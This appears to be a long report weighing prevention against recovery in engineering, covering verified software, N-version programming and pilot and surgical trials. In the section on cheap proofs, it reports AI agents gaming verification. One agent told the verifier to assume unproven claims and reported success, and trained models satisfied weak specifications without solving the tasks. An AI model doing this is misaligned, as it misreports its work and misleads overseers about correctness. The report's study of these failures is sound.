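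The programme began by arguing for recovery because some failures are inevitable, but recovery can also make sense when failures are foreseeable and easy to prevent. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) describes the Google search engine's cluster of about 8,000 machines. Around 1% of them had a memory failure each year, or more than one a week. Error-correcting memory would have prevented these failures, but companies often left such protection out to save money. When machines are cheap and interchangeable, replacing a broken one can cost less than preventing the fault.

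Candea, Cutler and Fox developed one of the programme's main techniques in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (2004). When monitoring software detects that part of a system seems to have failed, a recovery manager restarts the smallest group of components that might contain the fault. If the trouble continues, it restarts progressively larger groups until the fault disappears or a person has to step in. Fox reports that partial restarts made recovery three to four times faster at a satellite ground station.

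A restart can cure a bug that nobody has diagnosed, because it returns the program to its starting state, which its developers have tested more than any other. Candea and colleagues therefore don't need an accurate model of the whole system, which they consider nearly impossible to build for a large internet service. They learn how faults spread by causing some and watching what happens.

The monitors still need a partial specification, though recovery needs a much shorter one than prevention does. One monitor checks for a regular signal from each machine, and another sends the database a query and checks the answer. If a fault affects neither the signal nor the answer to the test query, the monitors won't detect it and the manager won't restart anything.

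### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for how downtime is divided up. In April 2002 the auction site eBay had a 280-minute outage, which made the news and hurt customers' loyalty. Fox points out that one six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Many short failures are better than one long one for a shop, but they could be far worse for a heart-lung machine. A single long stoppage would kill one patient, whereas six minutes without circulation every week might kill a different patient each time.

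The formula also counts a system as available when it is running but giving wrong results. A hospital database that runs all year has perfect availability even if it shows one patient's allergies under another patient's name.

More importantly, the formula assumes that repair undoes all the damage. Candea and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the system being software. They write that civil engineers in California have to make buildings durable because a collapse is irreversible, whereas software engineers might let a "building" crumble and replace it milliseconds later. But software often controls things outside the computer, and restarting an infusion pump doesn't remove the drug it has already given the patient.

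Recovery can fail too. Brown and Patterson warn that recovery code often contains bugs because it is hard to test, so they want engineers to deliberately trigger failures in live systems and hold fire drills for staff. In a chapter on designing for recovery, Google notes that engineers who rush out a security fix are more likely to beat the attackers but have less time to test the fix, and may install a new fault everywhere.

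The formula also leaves out cost. Halving repair time has the same effect as doubling time to failure, but one may cost a hundred times more than the other. Candea and colleagues favour repair time partly because people can measure it. Few customers own enough disks to check a manufacturer's claim that a disk lasts 120 years on average, but an hour-long repair is easy to time. This is a good reason to publish repair times but a poor reason to value them more highly, since a team judged on average repair time has little incentive to work on a rare failure that nobody can repair. Candea and colleagues state that they are not asking for less debugging.

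The distinction between prevention and recovery also depends on which layer of a system is being considered. If a disk fails and its controller switches to a spare within milliseconds, the disk engineer sees a fast recovery, while the customer sees no failure. Fox credits Lisa Spainhower with the observation that quick repair in one layer of a system lengthens the time to failure in the layer above. Anyone comparing an organisation's spending on prevention and recovery therefore has to choose a layer first.

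### The economists' version

Economists have studied a similar choice since Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), which defines *self-protection* as spending that makes a loss less likely and *self-insurance* as spending that makes it smaller. A burglar alarm is self-protection, and a sprinkler that confines a fire to one room is self-insurance. The two terms correspond roughly to prevention and recovery, though self-insurance also includes measures that reduce a loss without any action after the failure.

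If a loss of size L has probability p, the expected loss is p × L. The savings from a little more spending are then:

- on prevention, the fall in p multiplied by L
- on recovery, p multiplied by the fall in L

With a fixed budget, and a manager who cares only about the average loss, the best split is the one at which the last dollar on each side saves the same. If the last dollar on prevention saved three dollars and the last dollar on recovery saved two, moving a dollar from recovery to prevention would gain about one. (When one side is a worse buy even for its first dollar, it gets nothing.)

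By this rule, a common argument for resilience is incomplete. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) calls for a shift from prevention to resilience in computer security because absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable. Absolute security is unaffordable, but nobody has to buy it. The next dollar spent on prevention can still be well worth spending even when the last and most expensive part of prevention is not.

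The rule also partly supports the critics' fear that resilience crowds out prevention. The saving from prevention is proportional to L, so better recovery that halves the loss also halves the value of preventing that loss. A manager who then spends less on prevention is acting sensibly, provided recovery works as well as the manager thinks.

People who dislike risk don't always want more of both prevention and recovery. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives the example of someone who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Paying 30 would cut that chance to 35%. This lowers the expected loss by 30, the same as the price, so the person is no better or worse off on average. But if the loss happens anyway, the person ends up with 70 instead of 100. Peter shows that people who especially want to avoid the worst outcomes would turn the offer down.

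Suppose the same 30 were spent on recovery instead, with the same average value, cutting the loss from 100 to about 54. The worst outcome would improve from 100 to 116, and anybody who dislikes risk would accept. Caution can therefore favour recovery, contrary to the usual intuition that cautious people choose prevention. That intuition is more accurate for rare losses. Peter reports a result by Jullien and colleagues that greater aversion to risk increases spending on prevention if the probability of loss is low enough, though how low depends on people's preferences and is hard to measure.

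The examples so far put a price on every loss, but some losses are hard to price. Cook and Graham's *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* examines irreplaceable goods, for which an insurance payment can't buy a substitute. Recovery is much less useful for such goods.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and the numbers come from no real system. An organisation has 12 failures a year, which cost 100 each. It has six units of effort to spend. Spending x units on prevention divides the number of failures by 1 + x, and spending y units on recovery divides the cost of each by 1 + y. The yearly loss is therefore

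1,200 / ((1 + x)(1 + y)), with x + y = 6

The best split is three units each, which brings the loss down to 75. Moving one unit in either direction raises it to 80. If each unit of prevention did twice as much, dividing the number of failures by 1 + 2x, the best whole-number split would still be three units each, with a loss of 43.

The best split changes when one of the tools can't affect some of the failures. Suppose half the failures are unforeseeable and prevention can't reduce them. The number of failures is then 6/(1 + x) + 6, and the best split is one unit on prevention and five on recovery, for a loss of 150. Supporters of resilience usually have this situation in mind. The first unit of effort is still better used on prevention than on recovery until unforeseeable failures make up about 71% of the total.

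Suppose instead that prevention can reach every failure, but 1% of failures are unrecoverable and cost 10,000 each, however much the organisation spends on recovery. The best split is then 5:1, for a loss of 299. Before any spending, the unrecoverable failures cost 1,200 a year, slightly more than all the others together. Recovery therefore cannot reduce about half of the loss, much as prevention could not stop half of the failures in the previous case. Relying on a survey that counts failures without considering their cost can therefore lead to the wrong split.

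The two complications roughly cancel out when both apply and unrecoverable failures are as common among foreseeable failures as among unforeseeable ones. The best split returns to 3:3, but the loss is about 936.

| Assumption | Loss with 1 on prevention, 5 on recovery | Loss with 3 on each | Loss with 5 on prevention, 1 on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools work on every failure | 100 | **75** | 100 |
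| Half the failures are unforeseeable | **150** | 188 | 350 |
| 1% are unrecoverable | 699 | 374 | **299** |
| Both of these | 1,049 | **936** | 1,047 |

No budget can bring the loss in the last row below 600, because neither tool affects failures that are both unforeseeable and unrecoverable. The organisation suffers one about every 17 years and loses 10,000 each time. Even with a budget of 100 units instead of six, the loss would be about 624.

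In the example, the organisation can lower that floor only by reducing its exposure or by designing the system so that losses are reversible. If it ran the system half as much, or ran one half as large, it might have half as many of these failures, and the floor would fall to 300. Making half of the unrecoverable failures recoverable would also lower the floor to 300. Fox describes a project that wrapped an ordinary email server in a system-wide "undo", so that staff could reverse an administrator's mistake that would otherwise have destroyed people's mail. Neither measure requires anyone to predict the failure, but a smaller system does less, and an undo function needs storage and upkeep.

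Different formulas would give different splits. Dividing by 1 + x builds in steeply diminishing returns, which favour a more even split. Where returns don't diminish, it can make sense to put all the effort into prevention or all of it into recovery.

### Eliminate, reduce, then mitigate

Safety engineers often use a rule that requires no such estimates. Leveson gives it as an order of priority: eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise make it occur less often, and as a last resort reduce the harm it does.

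Leveson's example is the tubing that delivers drugs, oxygen and liquid food to hospital patients. If all the tubes share one kind of connector, a nurse can attach the food line to the wrong place. A manufacturer can eliminate this hazard by making connectors that don't fit each other, as aircraft makers do with wiring. Policies and training would make the mistake less common without ruling it out. Staff could also have a way to notice and reverse a wrong connection before it does serious harm. Universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, but Leveson suggests that the accidents that still happen with them may cost more in the long run than special connectors would.

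Following the strict order can lead to a very different split from the economists' rule. In the case where half the failures are unforeseeable, a manager who spent on recovery only after exhausting prevention would put all six units into prevention and lose 686 a year instead of 150. Leveson allows exceptions where following the order would require unacceptable trade-offs, and thinks the safest solution usually combines prevention with a way to reverse the hazard.

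There is still good reason to look first for ways to eliminate a hazard, because elimination doesn't have the diminishing returns of the worked example. Training may halve the number of wrong connections and then halve it again, but some will remain, while a connector that doesn't fit in the wrong place prevents them all. In the basic version of the example, though, using one unit of effort to remove a cause completely is worthwhile only if that cause produces more than a quarter of the failures.

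The connector, like the drip bag for vincristine, works no matter what led to the mistake. The example therefore underestimated prevention by assuming that no preventive measure could stop an unforeseeable failure. Suppose that barriers of this kind make half of the unforeseeable failures preventable. In the case with both complications, the best split then moves from 3:3 to 4:2, the loss falls from 936 to 638, and the floor falls to 300.

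The order also has a practical advantage over the economists' rule because it doesn't need probabilities. Leveson regards the probabilities that analysts calculate for complex systems as controversial. A hospital can decide to buy connectors that don't fit each other without knowing whether a wrong connection happens once in ten thousand times or once in a million. But without any probabilities, the hospital can't tell which of a thousand hazards to eliminate first, so the order works best for choosing among remedies for one hazard.

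### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply a layered model to the most extreme unrecoverable loss. They split the path to extinction into three stages, each with a layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a long-term recovery. (Resilience here means humanity's capacity to survive, which is narrower than the ability to adapt that resilience engineers study.) The probability of extinction from a given risk is

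p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Halving c, g or e halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare measures by how many times each can halve a probability for the same money, rather than by how many percentage points it removes. With invented values of 10% for c, 20% for g and 5% for e, p is 0.1%. Removing two percentage points from g would lower p by a tenth, while removing two from e would lower it by two-fifths.

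Spending on a layer that nearly always fails may do little good. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food for the survivors. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. If the budget is too small to exhaust the cheap improvements in one layer, it can be best to spend it all on that layer.

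This model partly answers the objection about unrecoverable failures. Extinction is completely unrecoverable, yet two of the model's three layers operate after something has already gone wrong. A pandemic that could end in extinction begins as an outbreak that doctors can contain. A failure described as unrecoverable is often unrecoverable only in its last stage, so fast detection and response can still help before then. This argument fails for a risk such as the asteroid, which leaves almost no time between the first damage and the global disaster.

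The multiplication gives the three layers equal value, which is correct only if extinction is the only outcome that matters. Halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that don't cause extinction, while halving e doesn't reduce the deaths from those catastrophes. Anyone who cares about those deaths has an additional reason to favour prevention.

One event can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion kept controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly notes that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing AI disasters and recovering from them.

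A shared cause of failure can make it much more likely that every layer fails at once. Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a shared cause knocks out all three 1% of the time, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall with failures otherwise unrelated, they fail together almost eleven times as often. A planner who finds such a cause may do more good by removing it than by strengthening any single layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their advice on dividing a budget doesn't account for interactions between layers.

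### Protection tuned to expected disturbances

The models so far assume that the planner knows roughly what will go wrong. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* studies what happens to an optimised system when that knowledge is wrong. Its model is a forest on a square grid. A spark lands somewhere, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive and can leave squares empty as firebreaks.

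A dense forest planted at random burns almost completely, because nearly all the trees connect. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by surrounding small patches with firebreaks in the dangerous areas and leaving large patches where sparks are rare. In the simulations, forests designed this way still had living trees on more than 90% of the grid after an average fire. Carlson and Doyle call such designs *highly optimized tolerance*. They withstand the expected sparks extremely well but are very sensitive to sparks in unexpected places and to small flaws, such as one tree growing in a firebreak.

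A smaller invented forest, with a western and an eastern half of 100 hectares each, shows why. The forester can build ten firebreaks in total. In either half, two firebreaks make three equal patches, three make four, and so on. One fire starts each year and burns one patch. The forester expects 90% of the fires to start in the west.

| Firebreaks | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the west | Average loss if 90% start in the east |
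|---|---|---|
| 8 in the west, 2 in the east | 13.3 hectares | 31.1 hectares |
| 5 in each half | 16.7 hectares | 16.7 hectares |

The first design is the best possible for the expected fires. The forester creates it by taking firebreaks away from the east, which leaves patches of 33 hectares there. Those patches do little harm as long as fires rarely start in the east, so a forester who judged the design by its record would see nothing wrong with it until the pattern of fires changed.

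Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of strength and fragility in computer networks, which cope well with the loss of a machine or a line but are extremely sensitive to bugs in their software. They stress that their forest model is an illustration and doesn't realistically represent any particular system. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model mathematically and found that the proportion of large fires falls off much faster with size than in real forests.

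Newman and colleagues also showed that a forester can reduce the fragility while giving up little yield. They had the forester give extra weight to very large losses instead of maximising the average number of surviving trees. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to large losses, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They conjectured, without testing it, that such a forest would also cope better with unexpected sparks and faulty firebreaks, because its largest patches are smaller. They caution that the loss of yield could be greater in other models.

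The remedy in both papers is a different kind of prevention, even though the forest model often suits arguments about resilience. The forester still builds firebreaks before the fire, but matches them less closely to a forecast. The equivalent of recovery would be a fire crew that can drive to either half of the forest. Nobody would need to predict where the fire will start, but the crew would need roads, water and enough warning to arrive before the patch has burned.

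The lesson about tuning also applies to the split between prevention and recovery. In the worked example, a manager who is convinced that half of all failures are unforeseeable will choose 1:5 and expect to lose 150. If prevention could have reached all the failures and 1% of them are unrecoverable, the manager will lose 699 instead of the 299 lost with a 5:1 split. A manager who chooses 5:1 when half of all failures are unforeseeable will lose 350 instead of 150. An even split is only about 25% worse than the best choice in either case, so it is a reasonable starting point when the manager doesn't know which case applies. Choosing a better split requires evidence of how much prevention and recovery each achieve in practice.

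## Experiments and audits on specified and verified software

Software developers have tried harder than most engineers to write complete specifications, and some have proved mathematically that their programs meet them. Researchers have then searched those programs for faults, and their results are unusually direct evidence of what prevention can achieve.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

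A test shows how a program behaves on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. For a machine-checked proof, a developer writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step in the proof, even if its author was careless or dishonest.

Suppose a developer specifies a sorting program with one rule, that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this rule, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A second rule, that the output must contain the same items as the input, would exclude this program. But the proof can't reveal that the second rule is missing, because it covers only the written rules.

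The guarantee also depends on the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold: the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Any of these can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, that made it display a false proof of the theorem as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified data-compression program with random inputs exposed a memory error in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

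### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined the verified research systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep several servers consistent with one another. The researchers read the code, simulated network and disk errors, and found 16 bugs.

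| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |

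They spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs. (One crash did occur in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified source. It ran out of memory, which the proof hadn't considered.)

IronFleet's servers correctly discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the servers no longer discarded duplicates, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap.

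Supporters of prevention can point out that the bugs appeared only where the proofs didn't apply. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in the code linking it to the network and disk. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that also verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the 11 bugs in this kind of code.

Supporters of resilience can reply that experts with unusually precise specifications still relied on false assumptions. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to keep working when a server fails.

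However, recovery code needs preventive work too. Six of the 11 bugs struck while a server was restarting after a crash or catching up on what it had missed. In the worst case, one recovering server could bring down all the others in turn. Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of automated tests that catches 13 of the 16 bugs, and testing before release is a form of prevention. Their study therefore shows that proof needs to be combined with testing, but it doesn't compare prevention with recovery. It also covers only three research prototypes, so it can't show how often verified software fails in use.

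*Keel* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Keel is a verified program that checks proofs inside an operating system's core. Its developers gave about 64 million deliberately corrupted proofs to both Keel and an unverified program that does the same job. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the unverified program showed five numbered bugs and some further failures.

A proof about a design protects much less than a proof about the program itself. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification and a machine-checked proof, but most programmers who use it translate the design into code by hand. Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, report bugs in every version they tested. In one popular version, a shortcut that the programmers had added for handling routine messages could cause two servers to act as leader at once. The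 formal specification also omits some practical matters, such as how to replace a server.

### When the specification is the hard part

Most programmers start with a vague complaint, such as a bug report. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a formal specification helps in that situation. For each of 500 bug reports from open-source projects, they used AI to produce a formal specification, a program that meets it and a proof. Then they gave the bug reports to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

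In one report, a user complains that a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires the plot's frame to contain every point and each side to touch at least one point. The second rule excludes frames that are larger than necessary.

Ma and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent's patch (its change to the code) passed tests that the agent couldn't see. They repeated the trials that involved proof with three verification systems.

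| What the agent received besides the bug report | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% (average 95.1%) |

Passing the tests didn't guarantee a correct patch. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors search for inputs on which the patches from the first row behaved differently from the human programmers' fix. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so 134 of the 425 patches that had passed the tests failed the audit. That is nearly a third of them. Ma and colleagues put it at about a quarter, which is the share of all 500 tasks. Some of the 134 patches may still be acceptable, because a bug report can allow more than one fix.

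A correct specification raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, roughly three of them because it revealed which code to change. When Ma and colleagues also required a proof, the success rate fell by only 0.9 points. But the AI that wrote these specifications could see the human fix and the hidden tests, and a programmer facing a new bug has neither. The 95.1% therefore measures how much a correct specification helps someone who already has one.

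Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in structured English. Agents given these passed the hidden tests even more often, on 97.8% of tasks, but only 80.0% survived an audit. Ma and colleagues conclude that a specification has to be formal to close the gap tests leave. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the formal patches had to satisfy a specification, while the English ones had to match the human fix on every input the auditors tried, including any behaviour the specification didn't mention.

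Agents that wrote their own specifications gained nothing from them. In a separate trial, Ma and colleagues asked the agent for a specification without a patch, and AI auditors passed only 56% of the results. The faults were very uneven (some specifications had more than one):

| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Covers only part of the behaviour that the bug report is about | 42.5% |
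| Rejects a correct program | 13.1% |
| Accepts a buggy version of a function that it does cover | 3.9% |
| Excludes inputs that the program should handle | 3.1% |
| Makes a false assumption about existing code | 1.9% |

The most common fault arises because a real fix often involves several functions. For example, a program might confuse days and months both when it imports dates and when it exports them. An agent might specify the import function perfectly, repair it and prove the repair correct, but the export function would still be broken and the proof would not reveal it.

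Specifications failed the audit on 92% of the tasks the agent didn't solve and on 51% of those it did, so the agent often solved a task without a good specification. Bad specifications may have caused some of the failures, but a difficult task could also lead to both a bad specification and a bad patch. These results come from a single model, and a later one may write better specifications.

### When proofs become cheap

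For decades, verification was rare because proofs took so much work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both proof and testing, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system core. Its 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and verifying it again after its developers added one feature took about a person-year. Hollnagel's complaint about descriptions that go out of date faster than anyone can write them also applied to proofs.

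Unclear requirements were another obstacle. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who do deductive verification and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-two people said the usefulness of verification depends on how critical the software is. Eleven said either that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined or that it is of little use when they aren't.

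AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to write proofs. Donaldson considers the best models of late 2025 much better at this than earlier ones, and ideal for use with proof checkers, which can reject the models' mistakes. But a checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, so Donaldson thinks reviewing and testing specifications has become more important than ever.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote nearly all of about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption and a messaging program, in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The verifier confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. For an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp estimates six hours of human supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. The time saving, based on this single comparison, is 40-fold,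 or about 20-fold after counting review and the preparation of the agents' instructions.

One function in the FrodoKEM code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. None of the proofs detected this serious fault. Philipp's agents found it when they ran known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct results, on the larger versions. The proofs covered only run-time errors, such as numbers too large for the computer to store, and included no statement of what the function should compute, though Philipp calls the case a correct proof of a wrong specification. The agent had specified only part of the behaviour, as in most of the faulty specifications in *SWE-Proof*.

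Another agent swapped two items in the formula for an encryption key. Again every proof succeeded, and the program seemed to connect properly. The fault showed only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

Agents also exploit gaps in what the verifier checks. In Philipp's project, one agent couldn't prove some claims, so it instructed the verifier to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models by rewarding programs that passed verification. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problems. OpenAI's boat-racing system similarly collected points without finishing the race. After Tan filtered out tasks with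 weak specifications and let the models retry after errors, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Speeding up proofs doesn't reduce the time needed to decide what the program should do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer needs 10 hours to work out a specification and 90 hours to prove that the program meets it. If AI cuts the proof time to a twentieth, the total falls from 100 hours to 14.5. The specification then takes more than two-thirds of the total, which can't fall below 10 hours however fast the proof becomes.

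AI can also do part of the validation. *Vero* (2026) records 38 cases in which machine-checked evidence showed that a specification in a set of test problems was false, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with another. An agent can find a contradiction without knowing what the author wanted, but a consistent specification of the wrong thing is much harder to spot. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 errors in another set of specifications. Human review alone found nine of them, and in all nine a machine had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. Proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three.

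Specifications that nobody has reviewed can still help find bugs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote both specifications and proofs for three existing software projects with almost no human work. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. A person can judge whether a reported bug matters, but when the agents report no bugs, the person still has to read the specification to know what they checked.

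Some developers now review the specification and never read the code. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes online-banking software built this way. The program appeared to work the first time, but once specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole sections. So the reviewer also needs a way to confirm that the code covers everything in the specification.

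AI has made it easier to prove that software meets its specification, but not much easier to work out what the specification should include. For someone dividing a budget, easier proof strengthens the case for prevention wherever people can say clearly what they want. The extra hours should go mostly to reading specifications against the relevant standards, running known-answer tests and connecting the program to independent ones, since these caught the faults that Philipp's proofs missed.

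### Independently written versions

Some engineers accept that every program will contain faults and try to keep those faults from doing harm. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. This method shares resilience engineering's premise that some faults will escape prevention, and it can work against faults that nobody foresaw. It is not resilience in the full sense, because it involves no adaptation.

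If each of three versions of a program fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures are unrelated. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

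The individual versions were very reliable, and 23 of them gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures had been unrelated. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The shared faults came mostly from hard parts of the problem. For example, several programs tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson had refined the specification after an earlier experiment and believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguities or gaps in it. People can therefore make the same mistake independently even when the instructions are clear.

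Knight and Leveson stressed that N-version programming might still be useful, though less than the theory predicted. They cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs. Shape of Code notes that later human studies had much lower error rates, perhaps because the 1986 programmers were students.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents built on 23 models. They gave each agent the original specification and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these versions failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 that would have occurred if the versions had failed independently.

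Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. It accounted for more than half of all failures, and the other 47 versions averaged about 173 each. The share that failed at least once fell much less, from 44% of single versions to 32% of groups of three.

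A shared mistake explains why. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be enormous if the points are nearly in line. Eighteen of the 48 versions failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. If all 18 made this mistake, 31% of all groups of three versions would contain at least two of them, and voting would choose the wrong answer. That would account for nearly every group that failed.

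Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five versions, the figure was 24%. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, where a backup would be most useful. The 12 models tested didn't include the strongest ones available in 2026, so the percentages may differ for those models.

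Engineers can't easily settle the matter by testing the combined system for longer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing can't establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, whether it uses one version or several. If a system fails once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 114,000 years on average to observe one failure, or run 1,000 copies for about 114 years.

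Multiple versions can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. This works well where stopping is safe, and it doesn't require a majority vote. But if both programs contain the same mistake, they produce the same wrong output and the signal can stay green.

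## Controlled trials with pilots, surgeons and hospital teams

People do most of the adapting that resilience engineers study, and researchers can run experiments on them. They change how pilots train or what a surgical team has available in an emergency, keep everything else as similar as they can, and count what goes wrong. Each of the main trials varies either prevention or response, so none compares an hour spent on one with an hour spent on the other. But they can measure how much good each kind of work does, which the budget models had to assume.

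### Pilots who practised with surprises

Regulations require airline pilots to pass tests on standard emergencies, and airlines often train them in the same predictable way. In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, reported an experiment on whether less predictable practice works better. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to them. The researchers assigned the pilots at random to two groups of ten, except that they moved three pilots to balance the groups' experience.

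Both groups of pilots spent about 30 minutes practising with a failed engine or a failed rudder. The control group knew what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times in a row. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after their first attempt. The failures alternated for this group, and details such as the wind and the timing changed from run to run.

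In the main test, one engine lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures separately but never together, and nobody had taught them how to land in that state. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four control pilots lost control in the air. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but with so few pilots the size of the benefit is very uncertain: between 27 and 87 percentage points by a standard calculation.

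The pilots also faced a failure that neither group had practised, in which the airspeed indicator gradually came to read too low. Those with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it, and the control group took 136. The true effect of varied practice could be anything from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. So varied practice helped with a new combination of familiar failures, but the experiment doesn't show that it made pilots better at handling surprises in general, and resilience needs at least some of that general ability.

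The benefit required no extra simulator time. During practice, the pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the worse one. The pilots took the test straight after practice, and nobody checked how long the benefit lasted.

Later research has not settled much of this. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* recommends training for unexpected events but says researchers still need to assess how pilots' experience affects their reactions. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports two experiments with trainee pilots. They varied how urgent the unexpected event was but did not vary how the trainees had prepared for it.

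### Checklists for a crisis

Cardiac arrest and massive bleeding are common in a large hospital's operating rooms but can be rare for any one surgeon or nurse. A crisis checklist gives the team a written list of the many steps they would otherwise have to remember under pressure.

*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013) tested checklists for operating-room crises with 17 teams from three institutions. Each team handled half of its simulated crises with the checklists and half from memory, assigned at random. Across 106 simulations, the teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them. After adjusting for institution, scenario, learning and fatigue, the researchers estimated that the checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%).

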